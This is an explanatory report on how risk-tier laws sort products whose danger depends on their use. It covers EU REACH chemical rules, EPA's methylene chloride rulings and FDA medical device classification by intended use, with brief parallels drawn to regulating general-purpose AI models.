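# Risk tiers for technology whose danger depends on its use: the record in chemicals and medical devices, and what it predicts for AI models

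## Risk tiers and products with many uses

Many safety laws sort products into risk tiers, which determine the safety duties that apply to each product. A low-tier product may need little more than a label, while a high-tier one may need tests, an outside review or a permit before a firm can sell it. The European Union (EU) and the United States regulate medical devices this way. EU chemicals law imposes heavier duties on some substances than on others, and a 2024 EU law also sorts artificial intelligence (AI) systems into tiers.

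Assigning a product to a risk tier is easiest when the product has one use. A general-purpose product, which firms sell for many uses with different risks, is harder to place because a single tier covers both its harmless and its dangerous uses.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Methylene chloride (dichloromethane) is a solvent that evaporates quickly. Its uses include adhesives, sealants, degreasers, cleaners and automobile products, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Risk Management for Methylene Chloride*. Until November 2019, American consumers could also buy it as a paint stripper.

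The hazard of methylene chloride is the harm its properties could cause, whatever its use. The *Final Risk Evaluation for Methylene Chloride* lists damage to the nervous system from short-term exposure, and liver effects and cancer from long-term exposure. Enough vapour makes a person lose consciousness and stop breathing; EPA (2023) counted 85 documented deaths between 1980 and 2018.

Exposure is how much of that hazard reaches people or the environment in a given use. A chemical plant that consumes the solvent inside a sealed reactor lets very little of it out, while someone who strips a bathtub with the window shut breathes in a lot. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm in an actual use. It depends on both hazard and exposure, so the same solvent poses different risks in the reactor and the bathtub. The same applies to food. Linseed and bitter apricot kernels release hydrogen cyanide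 when people chew them, but Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) expects no ill effects in anyone who follows the consumption instructions, because the quantities are small.

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), in its *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment* (2016), calculates a "risk characterisation ratio" by dividing the estimated exposure by the "derived no-effect level", roughly the highest exposure at which assessors expect no harm. If the no-effect level for a vapour is 100 milligrams per cubic metre of air and a worker breathes 5, the ratio is 0.05. A ratio of 4 means the exposure is four times the no-effect level. For effects with no safe threshold, such as some cancers, assessors may use a level of very low concern instead, so a ratio below 1 does not mean that they expect no harm.

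Under ECHA's method, a supplier shows control of risk only when the ratio stays below one in every use, for every population, route and duration of exposure, so a good result in one use cannot make up for a bad one in another. The assessment covers only normal operation, not faults or accidents. A separate EU law, the Seveso directive, deals with major accidents at sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances.

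### Why lawmakers use tiers

A regulator cannot study every use of every product, and firms want to know their duties before they invest. Tiers answer both needs, at some cost in precision. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, credits risk-based law with setting clear priorities, steering scarce enforcement resources towards the products that pose the greatest risks, and balancing benefits against harms. Drawing on the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, he distinguishes four aims a regulator might have: to remove all risk, to bring it down to an acceptable level, to cut it until the cost becomes unbearable, or to weigh each reduction against its cost. Tiers suit the last aim best, since they let duties rise with risk. (A trade association for technology companies, CCIA Europe, supported Ebers's paper. That matters more for his criticisms of AI law than for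 this general account.)

The EU's AI Act is the clearest case. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes four risk tiers (minimal, limited, high and unacceptable), with essentially no requirements in the lowest.

The EU's 2006 chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), requires companies that make or import a substance to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). For many hazardous substances, they must also write exposure scenarios, which set out the conditions for using the substance safely in each stated use. They must pass these down the supply chain to customers with the safety data sheet, which covers the substance's hazards and safe use.

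Medical device rules in the EU and the US sort products largely by intended use ("intended purpose" in EU law), meaning the use a maker states or promotes. Once a device is on the market for that use, doctors may use it for something else, which Americans call off-label use.

Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. The EU's legal term for them is general-purpose AI models. The most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models.

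### Three ways to sort a product

Any tier system needs a criterion for deciding which tier a product falls into. Most criteria are one of three types, which differ in what facts are needed to apply them, who has those facts, and how early they have them.

A law can assign products to risk tiers by their own properties. For a chemical, these include toxicity and flammability, as measured by tests; for an AI model, they are what tests show it can do. The maker either has the test results or can pay for them. Most can exist before the first sale, though a chemical's long-term effects may take years to appear and a model's abilities can come to light after release. ChemSec, a campaign group, argues for this criterion in *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026). It wants the EU to regulate the most harmful substances by their intrinsic hazards combined with a general concern about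 exposure, instead of relying on detailed calculations for each use. One of its reasons is that nobody can manage a chemical's risks before knowing its hazards. The drawback is that hazard alone would put the apricot kernels in the same tier as a cylinder of cyanide gas.

Tiers based on scale are easier to apply. Under REACH, a registrant must carry out a chemical safety assessment once it reaches 10 tonnes a year, according to a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. For AI models the usual measure is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The supplier has records of its tonnage as the year's sales come in and of its compute by the end of training, and an outsider can check both figures without any toxicology. Tonnage is a rough guide to exposure, since more tonnes suggest that more of a substance reaches people, whereas compute is a rough guide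 to hazard, since more compute suggests a more capable model. Neither figure indicates who will use the product or for what.

The third possibility is to sort by intended use, which the maker states on a label, in a manual or in an advertisement before anyone buys the product. Only downstream users, the businesses and individuals who use, adapt or build on a supplier's product, know how it is actually used. They know this only afterwards, and each knows only their own small part. REACH tries to close this gap with documentation. Its Article 14, reproduced by the website REACH Online, requires exposure scenarios to address all of the registrant's identified uses. Annex I, on the same site, adds the operating conditions and protective measures that suppliers apply or recommend to downstream users.

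The gap is wider for a foundation model. Ebers argues that its many possible purposes make it impossible for the provider to foresee, assess and mitigate concrete risks. He concludes that law should regulate applications, not the underlying technology, which is close to the opposite of ChemSec's advice for the worst chemicals. Much of the disagreement is about who should bear the burden when nobody has good facts about use. Waiting for those facts leaves the public exposed to the risk in the meantime, while regulating on hazard burdens the makers and users of harmless applications.

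### One substance, three uses

Suppose a company sells 1,000 tonnes of a toxic solvent a year. Plants that use it in closed systems buy 900 tonnes, factories that coat metal parts buy 90, and the remaining 10 go into a consumer spray.

| Use | Tonnes | Exposure ÷ safe limit | Share of tonnes × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed plants | 900 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Factory coating | 90 | 0.6 | 0.054 |
| Consumer spray | 10 | 4 | 0.040 |
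| All uses | 1,000 | | 0.139 |

The weighted average is 0.139, about a seventh of the safe limit, so the substance looks safe, but people who use the spray breathe four times the limit. The spray adds less to the average than the closed plants do because so little of it is used. If the other figures stayed the same, the spray could reach 90 times the limit before the average climbed to one. Tonnage also doesn't show how many people are exposed. Ten tonnes fills 25,000 cans of 400 grams, while a handful of plants might use 900 tonnes with a few hundred staff. ECHA requires every ratio to stay below one, which rules out this sort of averaging, and the solvent fails that test because of the spray.

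The coating factories pass at 0.6 of the limit, but ECHA's method also adds up a person's exposures from different sources. A worker who takes in another 0.5 of the limit from a product at home reaches 1.1 times the limit.

Suppose a law regulates the solvent under two tiers, basic and strict, and strict is the right tier for any use above the safe limit. The property criterion puts every toxic substance in the strict tier, and the tonnage criterion puts any supplier selling 100 tonnes or more there.

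| Sorting criterion | Closed plants | Factory coating | Consumer spray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own properties | strict | strict | strict |
| Tonnes, one supplier for all uses | strict | strict | strict |
| Tonnes, separate supplier for the spray | strict | strict | basic |
| Intended use, maker states the spray | basic | basic | strict |
| Intended use, maker does not state the spray | basic | basic | basic |

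Sorting by properties puts the whole product in the higher tier because of the spray, including the 990 tonnes whose users stay under the limit. This is over-classification, a tier too high for the risk of most of a product's uses. Sorting by tonnes also puts the product in the higher tier, but only because of the total amount sold. If a small firm took over the spray business, it would sell only the dangerous product and land in the basic tier. This is under-classification, a tier too low for the risk of the product's actual uses. The real REACH threshold for a safety assessment is 10 tonnes, which the firm would just meet. If it sold 9 tonnes, it would not need the assessment.

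Intended use gives the correct tier for all three uses if the maker states them all. If the maker sells the solvent "for industrial use" and a customer fills the cans, both stated uses fall in the basic tier and the spray reaches shops without strict duties. Intended use is the most accurate criterion, but it depends more than the others on what the maker chooses to state and on customers the maker may never meet.

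EPA has judged methylene chloride both use by use and as a whole substance. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US chemicals law, it reviewed 53 "conditions of use", which include manufacture and disposal as well as ordinary applications. In 2020 it ruled on each one separately and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 and none in six, according to *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride* (Bergeson, 2026), an account by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. In 2022 it replaced those findings with one verdict on the whole chemical, partly because exposures exceeded its benchmarks in uses across most of the chemical's life cycle. This time EPA did not assume that workers always wear protective equipment, and it attributed the verdict to 52 of the 53 uses. Its assumption about how people behave had changed while the hazard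 stayed the same, and any criterion based on use has this weakness.

The duties still varied by use. EPA's 2024 rule banned all consumer uses and most industrial and commercial ones. It let others, including laboratory work and stripping paint from safety-critical aircraft parts, continue under strict workplace protections. A federal appeals court struck down the rule and the risk determination behind it in September 2026. An older, much narrower ban on consumer paint strippers remains in force. Six years of use-by-use regulation left American consumers and workers with no wider rule than they had in 2019, though one case cannot settle whether the approach is workable.

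### What the evidence can bear

The record in chemicals, devices and AI consists of legal texts, court rulings, inspections, harm data and experiments, and some of these are more useful than others for a given question.

Legal texts are the best source on who owes which duty and when, but they are poor evidence of what happens in a workshop. EPA explained that it had stopped assuming that workers wear protective equipment because some workers fall outside the federal workplace standards, some employers break them, and many of the exposure limits date from the 1970s and are, in the workplace safety agency's words, "outdated and inadequate". Someone who read only those standards would have missed the first two problems.

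Court rulings show where a legal category fails when challenged and why, but it is easy to read too much into them. In the 2026 methylene chloride case, *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the judges found EPA's analysis arbitrary and not supported by the substantial evidence the statute requires. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) explains that this standard is tougher than the one in ordinary US administrative law. The judges were assessing how well EPA supported its decision, so their ruling does not show that the solvent is safe. Rulings are also a skewed sample, because they exist only where someone had the money and the motive to sue.

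Inspection reports give more direct evidence of what firms do than statutes or judgments. But inspectors often go where they expect trouble, so the failure rate among inspected firms may overstate the rate in the whole market. It also matters what they check, because a complete safety data sheet in the office is weak evidence that anyone on the factory floor follows it.

Harm data come closest to measuring what the laws are meant to prevent, but they have many gaps. The count of 85 methylene chloride deaths is a minimum because it includes only documented cases, and it gives no rate without the number of people who used the solvent. Harm data also capture sudden harms better than slow ones, because a body beside an open can points to the cause, whereas a liver cancer twenty years later usually does not. Even so, the data can correct a wrong impression. Most of the 85 people died at work,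 while the ban that survives covers consumer products. Recall records have similar gaps because they omit faults that nobody reports.

Experiments can isolate a cause. If researchers give many people the same product descriptions and they choose different tiers, an unclear criterion is enough to explain the disagreement. But volunteers reading a description may choose differently from a company that a higher tier would cost money. Experiments with AI have a further problem, because developers replace their models so quickly that the one tested may be out of use by the time the results appear.

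## How REACH sorts chemicals and follows their uses

REACH combines all three sorting criteria. Tonnage determines how much a company must find out about a substance. The substance's properties determine whether the company must also study exposure, and its uses determine what conditions the company must write down. For a small group of very hazardous substances, companies also need permission for each use.

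### Tonnage bands

Article 5 of REACH, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), has the heading "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year cannot sell it in the EU until it has sent ECHA a registration dossier with data on the substance's properties. The dossier grows at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and each band keeps the requirements of the bands below it. These are the main additions:

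| Tonnes a year | What the company adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Physical properties such as flammability; tests for skin and eye irritation, skin allergy and mutations in bacteria; short-term toxicity to water fleas |
| 10 | A 28-day animal study; a screening test for harm to reproduction; short-term toxicity to fish; a chemical safety report |
| 100 | A 90-day animal study; a study of harm to unborn young; long-term toxicity to water life |
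| 1,000 | Unborn young in a second species; a longer study of reproduction; sometimes a cancer study |

In the top two bands, companies must propose the new animal studies to ECHA and wait for its approval. The cancer study is one of the few entries that depend on use. ECHA can require it only if earlier results give cause for concern and the substance either has widespread uses or reaches people often or over long periods.

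Each company's band depends only on its own tonnage. If three importers each bring 40 tonnes of the same solvent into the EU, all three fall in the 10-to-100-tonne band, although together they bring in 120 tonnes.

### Properties and labels

Companies that make or import at least 10 tonnes of a substance a year must carry out a chemical safety assessment and record it in a chemical safety report. The assessment starts with the substance's hazards. If the substance meets the criteria for one of the listed hazard classes, or if it persists in the environment and builds up in living things, the company must also estimate exposure in each use. For any other substance, the assessment ends with the hazards, and the company doesn't write an exposure scenario.

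Most of the hazard classes come from a separate EU law, the 2008 regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP). Under CLP, suppliers classify substances and mixtures by their properties and label them with matching symbols and warnings. These rules apply at any tonnage and don't depend on how the buyer plans to use the product, so a household bottle of caustic soda solution carries the same corrosion symbol as a factory drum of the same strength. This approach works less well when a hazard depends on the form in which people are exposed to the substance, as with titanium dioxide powder, whose classification the EU courts annulled.

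A new classification under CLP can change duties under REACH, although CLP itself does not limit what people do with a chemical. For example, once the EU lists a substance in either of the top two categories for causing cancer, REACH bars its sale to the general public above set concentrations. The substance moves to a higher tier for consumer sales even though people use it the same way as before.

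### The safe level and the ratio

The second part of the assessment produces the risk characterisation ratio, which is the estimated exposure divided by the safe level. The safe level for people is usually the derived no-effect level, and for rivers, soil and sewage works it is the predicted no-effect concentration. Under ECHA's guidance, companies calculate the level for people by dividing the highest dose that did no harm in an animal study by a series of factors, one for each thing the study leaves uncertain.

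Suppose rats show no harm in a 28-day study at a daily dose of 60 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The company divides that dose by 4 because small animals clear chemicals from their bodies faster, by 2.5 for other differences between rats and people, by 5 because some workers are more sensitive than others, and by 6 because 28 days is much shorter than a working life. The factors multiply to 300, so the safe level is 0.2 milligrams per kilogram a day. If a worker takes in 0.3 milligrams per kilogram a day, the ratio of exposure to the safe level is 1.5, and the use fails the assessment because exposure is above the safe level.

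At 100 tonnes the company needs a 90-day study, and the last factor falls from 6 to 2. If the rats again show no harm at 60 milligrams, the safe level rises to 0.6 and the same worker's ratio drops to 0.5. Nothing in the workplace has changed, but the company knows more about the chemical. A longer study can also find harm at a lower dose, which pushes the ratio up.

### From uses to exposure scenarios

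A supplier can assess only the uses it knows about. REACH treats a use as identified if someone in the supply chain intends it or if a direct customer tells the supplier about it in writing. Article 37, reproduced in reachonline.eu's *Downstream Users*, requires the customer to give enough detail for the supplier to prepare an exposure scenario, and requires distributors to pass the details up the chain. Trade associations have written "use maps", standard descriptions of the uses in their sector, so that each small firm doesn't have to describe its own. Suppliers also describe uses with shared codes, such as PROC5 for mixing in a batch process and PC35 for washing and cleaning products.

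For each identified use, the supplier drafts conditions covering how long a task lasts, how concentrated the substance is, whether the work is indoors, and what ventilation and gloves the workers have. It estimates the exposure under those conditions, often with a simple computer model, and divides it by the safe level. If the ratio is 1 or more, the supplier tightens the conditions and calculates again. Conditions that bring the ratio below 1 become the exposure scenario. If no realistic conditions do, the supplier can leave the use out or advise against it in the safety data sheet.

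Article 14, in reachonline.eu's *Registration of Substances*, requires suppliers to recommend these measures to customers where suitable. REACH also obliges downstream users to apply suitable measures and to act if their use falls outside the scenario.

Customers cannot always tell why a supplier's exposure scenarios leave out a use. In ECHA's *How downstream users can handle exposure scenarios* (2016), a detergent maker receives scenarios for industrial mixing and professional cleaning but none for consumers. ECHA advises it to ask the supplier, who may have forgotten consumers and can then send the missing scenario. If the supplier has decided not to support consumer use, the detergent maker has to take action itself or stop selling to households.

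### A coating firm's choices

Another of ECHA's examples is a company that applies fire-resistant coatings to structural steel, both on building sites and in its own workshop. The supplier's scenario for one substance in the coating covers manual coating outdoors for more than four hours a day, but does not mention indoor work. It includes no ventilation or breathing protection because the supplier did not think outdoor workers needed any.

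ECHA gives no figures, so this example uses an invented safe level of 50 milligrams per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift.

| Where and how the firm coats | Average exposure (mg/m³) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, as in the scenario | 30 | 0.6 |
| Workshop, all day | 120 | 2.4 |
| Workshop, all day, with extraction that removes 80% of the vapour | 24 | 0.48 |
| Workshop, two hours a day, no extraction | 30 | 0.6 |

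The workshop is safe in two of the three indoor cases by this measure. In the last one, though, the worker still breathes 120 milligrams while coating and could exceed a separate limit for short exposures. Skin contact also counts, and if it adds 0.3 of a safe level, the total with extraction is 0.78.

But even if the firm calculates a good ratio itself, the supplier's scenario does not cover the workshop. The firm has to choose one of several courses of action, and its deadlines run from the day it receives a safety data sheet for the registered substance.

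The firm can ask the supplier to cover indoor coating, and describe the room, the hours and the ventilation. The supplier must respond before its next delivery or within a month, whichever is later. It may decline, but must give its reasons in writing. Asking takes the firm little effort, though a company with a secret process may not want to describe it.

The firm could also move all coating outdoors, which satisfies the existing scenario but may be impractical in winter. It could switch to a coating without the substance, or buy from another supplier whose scenario covers workshops. ECHA gives the firm twelve months to put the supplier's measures in place or take one of these alternatives.

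Failing that, the firm can write its own chemical safety report for the workshop. It uses the calculation in the table, with the supplier's safe level and its own exposure figures. The firm keeps the report on site and does not send it to ECHA, but it must tell the agency within six months that it is preparing one, and finish within twelve. Article 38, in *Downstream Users* (2011), requires firms to report before they begin or continue a use outside the scenario. A firm that uses less than one tonne of the substance a year does not have to write the full assessment, but it must still notify ECHA, work out suitable protective measures and apply them.

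This arrangement sensibly gives the work to whoever knows the workshop, but nobody checks the result in advance. ECHA learns that a use exists outside the supplier's scenario, and a national inspector may later ask for the paperwork.

ECHA also allows "scaling" when a firm's use is covered but its conditions differ slightly. In one example, a supplier's scenario covers metalworking fluid with up to 10% of a substance, and a firm sells a version with 25%. If exposure rises in proportion to concentration, a worker would have to cut an eight-hour task to 3.2 hours to keep exposure the same (8 × 10 ÷ 25). Firms may scale only if the supplier has provided a method that fits the use.

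Control is looser at the next step in the supply chain. ECHA describes a firm that mixes a volatile solvent into products for plastics processors. The exposure scenario supports using the solvent only in closed systems, and the firm does not know whether all its customers have them. It must state this condition in the safety data sheet it sends them. The customers must then check their own equipment, so the final safeguard depends on people who may not know what an exposure scenario is.

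### Lighter duties for intermediates

An intermediate is a substance that a factory makes in order to turn it into another. REACH does not apply to an intermediate that never leaves the reaction equipment. Companies must still register intermediates that they isolate and then store or ship, but with a much shorter dossier. They submit the information they already have and need not run new tests, unless they ship more than 1,000 tonnes of the intermediate a year, in which case they must also provide the data required for the lowest tonnage band.

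To qualify, the company must keep the substance under strictly controlled conditions, rigorously containing it throughout its life. For an intermediate that moves between companies, the registrant must either confirm that these conditions are met or state that the user has confirmed it. Isolated intermediates are exempt from authorisation.

REACH requires less information for contained uses because containment leaves little exposure to assess. This is the largest reduction in requirements a company can get from how it describes its use. For example, tonnes of a solvent bound for sealed reactors may need a less detailed file than a van-load of the same solvent for spray cans.

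### Permission and bans

Registration covers most substances and lets a company start selling once its file is complete. REACH also has two stronger instruments, which differ in who has to act.

Authorisation begins with the candidate list, which names substances "of very high concern". These include substances that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction, substances that persist and accumulate in nature, and others of similar concern, such as some that disrupt hormones. An EU member state or ECHA proposes a substance based on its properties. As soon as a substance is listed, anyone who sells a finished article containing more than 0.1% of it by weight must tell business customers, and must reply within 45 days if a consumer asks.

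The European Commission, the EU's executive, then moves some of the listed substances to an authorisation list and gives each one a sunset date. After that date no company may use the substance or sell it for use without an authorisation, whatever the tonnage, unless an exemption applies. Applicants must submit an exposure assessment and an analysis of alternatives for each use they want authorised. The Commission can grant the authorisation if the applicant controls the risk adequately, which in practice means a ratio below 1. It can also do so if the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. A carcinogen with no safe threshold can be authorised only on the second ground. Each authorisation has a review date.

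Customers may rely on their supplier's authorisation if they keep to its conditions and notify ECHA. The authorisation number must also appear on the label, according to EU-OSHA. Chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in metal plating, prompted a dispute over how precisely an applicant must describe a use.

To put a substance on REACH's candidate list, officials need only show that it has certain properties. Under authorisation, companies that want to keep using the substance have to make the case for each use.

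Restriction reverses that burden. A member state or ECHA has to show an unacceptable risk that calls for EU-wide action, two expert committees review the proposal, and the Commission decides with the member states. A restriction can be a total ban, a concentration limit or a condition on one use, and it can apply to any amount of a substance. For example, EU law has barred sales of paint strippers with 0.1% or more of methylene chloride to consumers and professionals since 2011. Member states can make exceptions for trained professionals, and industrial sites can use the strippers with proper ventilation and protective equipment. The restriction does not cover the solvent's other uses.

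If nobody applies for an authorisation, the use becomes illegal at the sunset date. If nobody proposes a restriction, the use goes on.

### One verdict or 53 in the United States

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), EPA does the work that REACH assigns to suppliers. Since Congress amended the act in 2016, EPA has had to decide, without weighing costs, whether existing chemicals present an "unreasonable risk" under their conditions of use, and to restrict those that do. The statute refers to both the chemical and its uses, and EPA has interpreted it in two ways.

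EPA's 2017 procedural rule called for a verdict on each use of a chemical. In May 2024, *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (EPA, 2024) replaced these with a single verdict on the chemical. EPA would then name the uses that "significantly contribute" to the risk, according to AIHA (2024), the association of workplace exposure specialists. The 2024 rule also stopped EPA from leaving any use or exposure route out of an evaluation.

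The Trump administration moved back towards the older reading. In May 2025 EPA told the court in the methylene chloride case that it would no longer defend two of its earlier positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). That September EPA proposed to rescind or revise parts of the 2024 rule and return to judging each use separately. *EPA's Proposed Course Corrections to TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures* sets out EPA's argument that a verdict on the whole chemical forces every use into the rule-making stage, even uses in which EPA found no unreasonable risk. The proposal would also let EPA exclude some uses and exposures from an evaluation, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, which counts it as the third version of these procedures since 2016.

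EPA forecast a final rule for April 2026 and then for July. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) still listed the change as a proposal that summer. In August, EPA's draft evaluation of ethylene dibromide, a fumigant and fuel additive, still used the 2024 rule's language, identifying "significant contributions" to unreasonable risk (Bergeson, *EPA Draft TSCA Risk Evaluation of Ethylene Dibromide*, 2026).

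According to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026), the Fifth Circuit held that the act requires EPA to judge each condition of use, and that EPA may restrict a use only as far as necessary to remove an unreasonable risk. The judges also rejected EPA's assumption that workers go without protective equipment. Other federal appeals courts need not follow the ruling. In August 2026 a group of states defended the 2024 approach in a Third Circuit case about trichloroethylene, another solvent. In a brief published by the California Attorney General (2026), they argued that EPA properly targeted the risk of the chemical as a whole.

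The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, from the business lobby the US Chamber of Commerce, argues the opposite, that the single verdict overstated risk. A single verdict can do this, because one bad use may count against fifty good ones. But judging each use separately can miss the combined exposure of a person who meets the same chemical at work, at home and in the air outside. REACH reduces this problem by having suppliers add up a person's exposures as well as check each use, though a supplier can add only the sources it knows about.

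For methylene chloride, the choice between judging each use and judging the whole chemical mattered less than the litigation suggests. EPA's use-by-use review had already found unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53 uses, so a single verdict could add at most six. The exposure limit mattered more. Jones reports that the 2024 rule set an eight-hour limit of 2 parts per million, against 25 in the existing workplace standard. A worker who breathes 10 parts per million is at 0.4 times the old limit and five times the new one.

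REACH also produces assessments faster than EPA does. Beveridge & Diamond report that EPA had agreed in court to finish eleven chemical evaluations during 2026 and had finished one by midsummer. A regulator that studies every use itself gets through few chemicals, while REACH obtains thousands of assessments by letting companies write them, which requires trusting the companies.

### The revision the Commission dropped

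In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the Commission promised to revise REACH and proposed several changes to how the law treats uses. It wanted to ban the most harmful substances from consumer products as a class, with exceptions for "essential" uses, much as ChemSec recommends. That would have replaced many separate arguments about exposure with the single question of whether society needs the use.

Another idea was a "mixture assessment factor", a safety margin to account for people's exposure to many chemicals at once. With a factor of 5, a supplier would have to keep each ratio below 0.2. The coating workshop with its new extraction, at 0.48, would fail, and so would the outdoor work that the supplier already supports. The Commission also considered a standard electronic format for safety data sheets, so that a customer's software could read the conditions of use and compare them with the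 customer's own.

The plan slipped several times. In September 2025 the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of its impact assessments, rejected the first version. On 27 April 2026 Jessika Roswall, the commissioner for the environment, told members of the European Parliament that no proposal would come. She said that industry needs "certainty and predictability" and that reopening the law "would not be helpful" (Ranger, 2026, *EU REACH regulation*). The German chemical industry association welcomed the decision. *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in the National Law Review, points to growing pressure from member states, notably Germany, and from political parties. Both explanations could be true, since the governments and the industry were asking for the same certainty.

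The Commission still intends to simplify REACH by amending its annexes, which it can do through a committee of member states without the full legislative procedure. According to the National Law Review piece, changes to the registration and authorisation procedures appear to be ruled out, while heavier data requirements for the low tonnage bands remain possible. The annexes also contain the method for the safety assessment and the required contents of the safety data sheet, so a mixture factor or a new format for exposure scenarios could return through an amendment. The firm's lawyers point out that the EU made far-reaching changes to CLP this way when it added new hazard classes.

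## How medical devices are classed by intended use

Under REACH, suppliers have to find out what their customers do with a substance. Medical device law relies more on what the maker says the device is for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a laser sold for cutting soft tissue as a different product from the same laser sold for correcting short sight, and it requires much more evidence before a firm can sell the laser for use on eyes.

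### Classes and routes to market in the United States

US law defines a medical device as an article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Intended use therefore determines whether FDA regulates an object as a device, and it strongly influences the object's class.

The three classes reflect how much control a device needs, according to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014). For class I, the general controls that apply to all devices, such as manufacturing standards and injury reports, are enough. Class II devices need more, and FDA knows enough about them to write special controls, such as a performance test or a warning. MedTech Dive reports that electrosurgical tools, which cut tissue with high-frequency current, are in class II. For class III devices, FDA lacks the information to write such controls, so each maker normally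 has to show that its own device is safe and effective.

| Route to market | Typical devices | What the maker must show before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Most of class I, some of class II | Nothing, though general controls still apply |
| 510(k) clearance | Most of class II | Substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, the "predicate" |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | That general or special controls are enough |
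| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III | Safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials |

In a 510(k) review, FDA checks that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate and that any new technology does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the intended use is new, FDA finds the device "not substantially equivalent" and it goes into class III automatically, even if it is fairly harmless. Since 1997 makers have been able to ask FDA to lower the class of such a device through the De Novo process, and since 2012 they have been able to do so without first failing a 510(k) review. A device that comes through De Novo can then serve as a predicate for others.

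Under REACH, a use can continue unless someone proposes a restriction. US device law puts a new use in the top tier until the maker shows that it belongs lower, but this default applies only to uses the maker intends.

### How FDA establishes intended use

FDA's rule, 21 CFR 801.4, defines a product's intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its label. FDA infers that intent from outward evidence. The current text, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), lists labels, advertisements, spoken statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale.

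Suppose a firm sells a freezing probe that FDA has cleared for skin lesions, and learns that some surgeons use it on breast tumours. That knowledge alone does not make breast surgery an intended use. But if the firm also designs a tip that fits only breast surgery and sends its sales staff to breast clinics, FDA can conclude from the combined evidence that the firm is selling the probe for an uncleared use.

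Since 2021, FDA's rule has protected a firm that merely knows health care providers are using its device in a new way. That knowledge alone does not establish a new intended use, provided FDA has authorised or exempted the device. Industry had wanted tighter limits on the evidence FDA could consider, according to Reed Smith's *FDA Clarifies Evidence and Knowledge Requirements in Intended Use Final Rule*, but FDA kept the right to use any relevant source. G2 Intelligence's *Final Rule Clarifies Liability for Off-Label Uses* explains that FDA wanted broader evidence to help it stop the sale of dangerous and fraudulent products.

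Intended use can also change after a product leaves the factory. A distributor who sells the probe for a different purpose must supply adequate labelling for that purpose. A significant change in a device's intended use requires a new 510(k).

### From "cut tissue" to treating a disease

Makers often bring a device to market for a general use, such as cutting soft tissue, and later want to name a specific one. In 1997 a Senate committee complained that FDA had no consistent way of deciding when the specific use requires premarket approval, and Congress told the agency to explain how it decides. FDA responded with *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998).

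The guidance ranks claims for treatment devices by how specific they are. The most general claims name only a function, such as "cut". More specific claims name a type of tissue, then an organ, then a disease or group of patients. The most specific claims state a clinical result, for example that a device makes lasting remissions more common in patients who also have chemotherapy. A narrower claim covers fewer uses but may need more evidence, because a claim to treat a cancer goes further than a claim to cut tissue cleanly.

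FDA weighs seven factors to distinguish the levels instead of setting a fixed boundary, and it warns against adding the factors up like a score. The table shows how they apply to the excimer laser. The laser's general use was cutting and coagulating soft tissue, and its specific use was photorefractive keratectomy, an operation that reshapes the front of the eye to correct short sight.

| Factor | Question | Laser for short sight |
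|---|---|---|
| Risk | Does the specific use bring new risks? | Yes, it could impair the patient's vision |
| Public health impact | Does it affect public health much more? | Yes, millions of people are short-sighted |
| Knowledge base | Do doctors already see it as part of the general use? | Probably not, as eye surgery is a separate field |
| Endpoints | Can the same measurements show success? | No, success means sharper vision |
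| Tool or treatment | Does the device help with a task, or is it the treatment? | It is the treatment |
| Adjunctive therapy | Does it need another product that the general use does not? | Perhaps, since surgeons must map the eye |
| Design changes | Do changes for this use make it worse at others? | Probably, if the maker tunes the beam to the eye |

FDA found the laser not substantially equivalent, so the sight-correcting version needed premarket approval, which FDA first granted in 1995. Its stated reasons were risk, public health impact and endpoints. The answers on the other four factors are inferences.

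FDA accepted wrinkle removal as part of a carbon dioxide laser's cleared use, skin resurfacing, because the purpose and the measure of success were nearly the same. For ultrasound, it accepted a claim to identify tendons and nerves as part of "evaluation of soft tissue", but rejected a claim to help tell benign breast lumps from malignant ones because a wrong answer could delay a biopsy.

The factors can support opposite decisions. FDA cleared condoms with a claim to prevent the spread of HIV based on their older, general use against sexually transmitted disease. Data on effectiveness were limited, but the mechanism was identical and the possible benefit was very large. In the prostate cancer case, by contrast, FDA asked for more proof from the maker of a device cleared for destroying soft tissue because the public health impact was large. Since public health impact can help or hurt a maker's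 case, a firm would struggle to predict the result from the list alone.

Surgeons used suction pumps to clear tissue and fluid during operations. When makers wanted to sell new versions for removing body fat, FDA required premarket approval, although the pumps still did the same thing mechanically. Suction would now be the operation itself rather than an aid to surgery, and it would be performed on large numbers of healthy people. Removing a lot of fat also raised questions that the older pumps had not, such as changes in metabolism and permanently loose skin.

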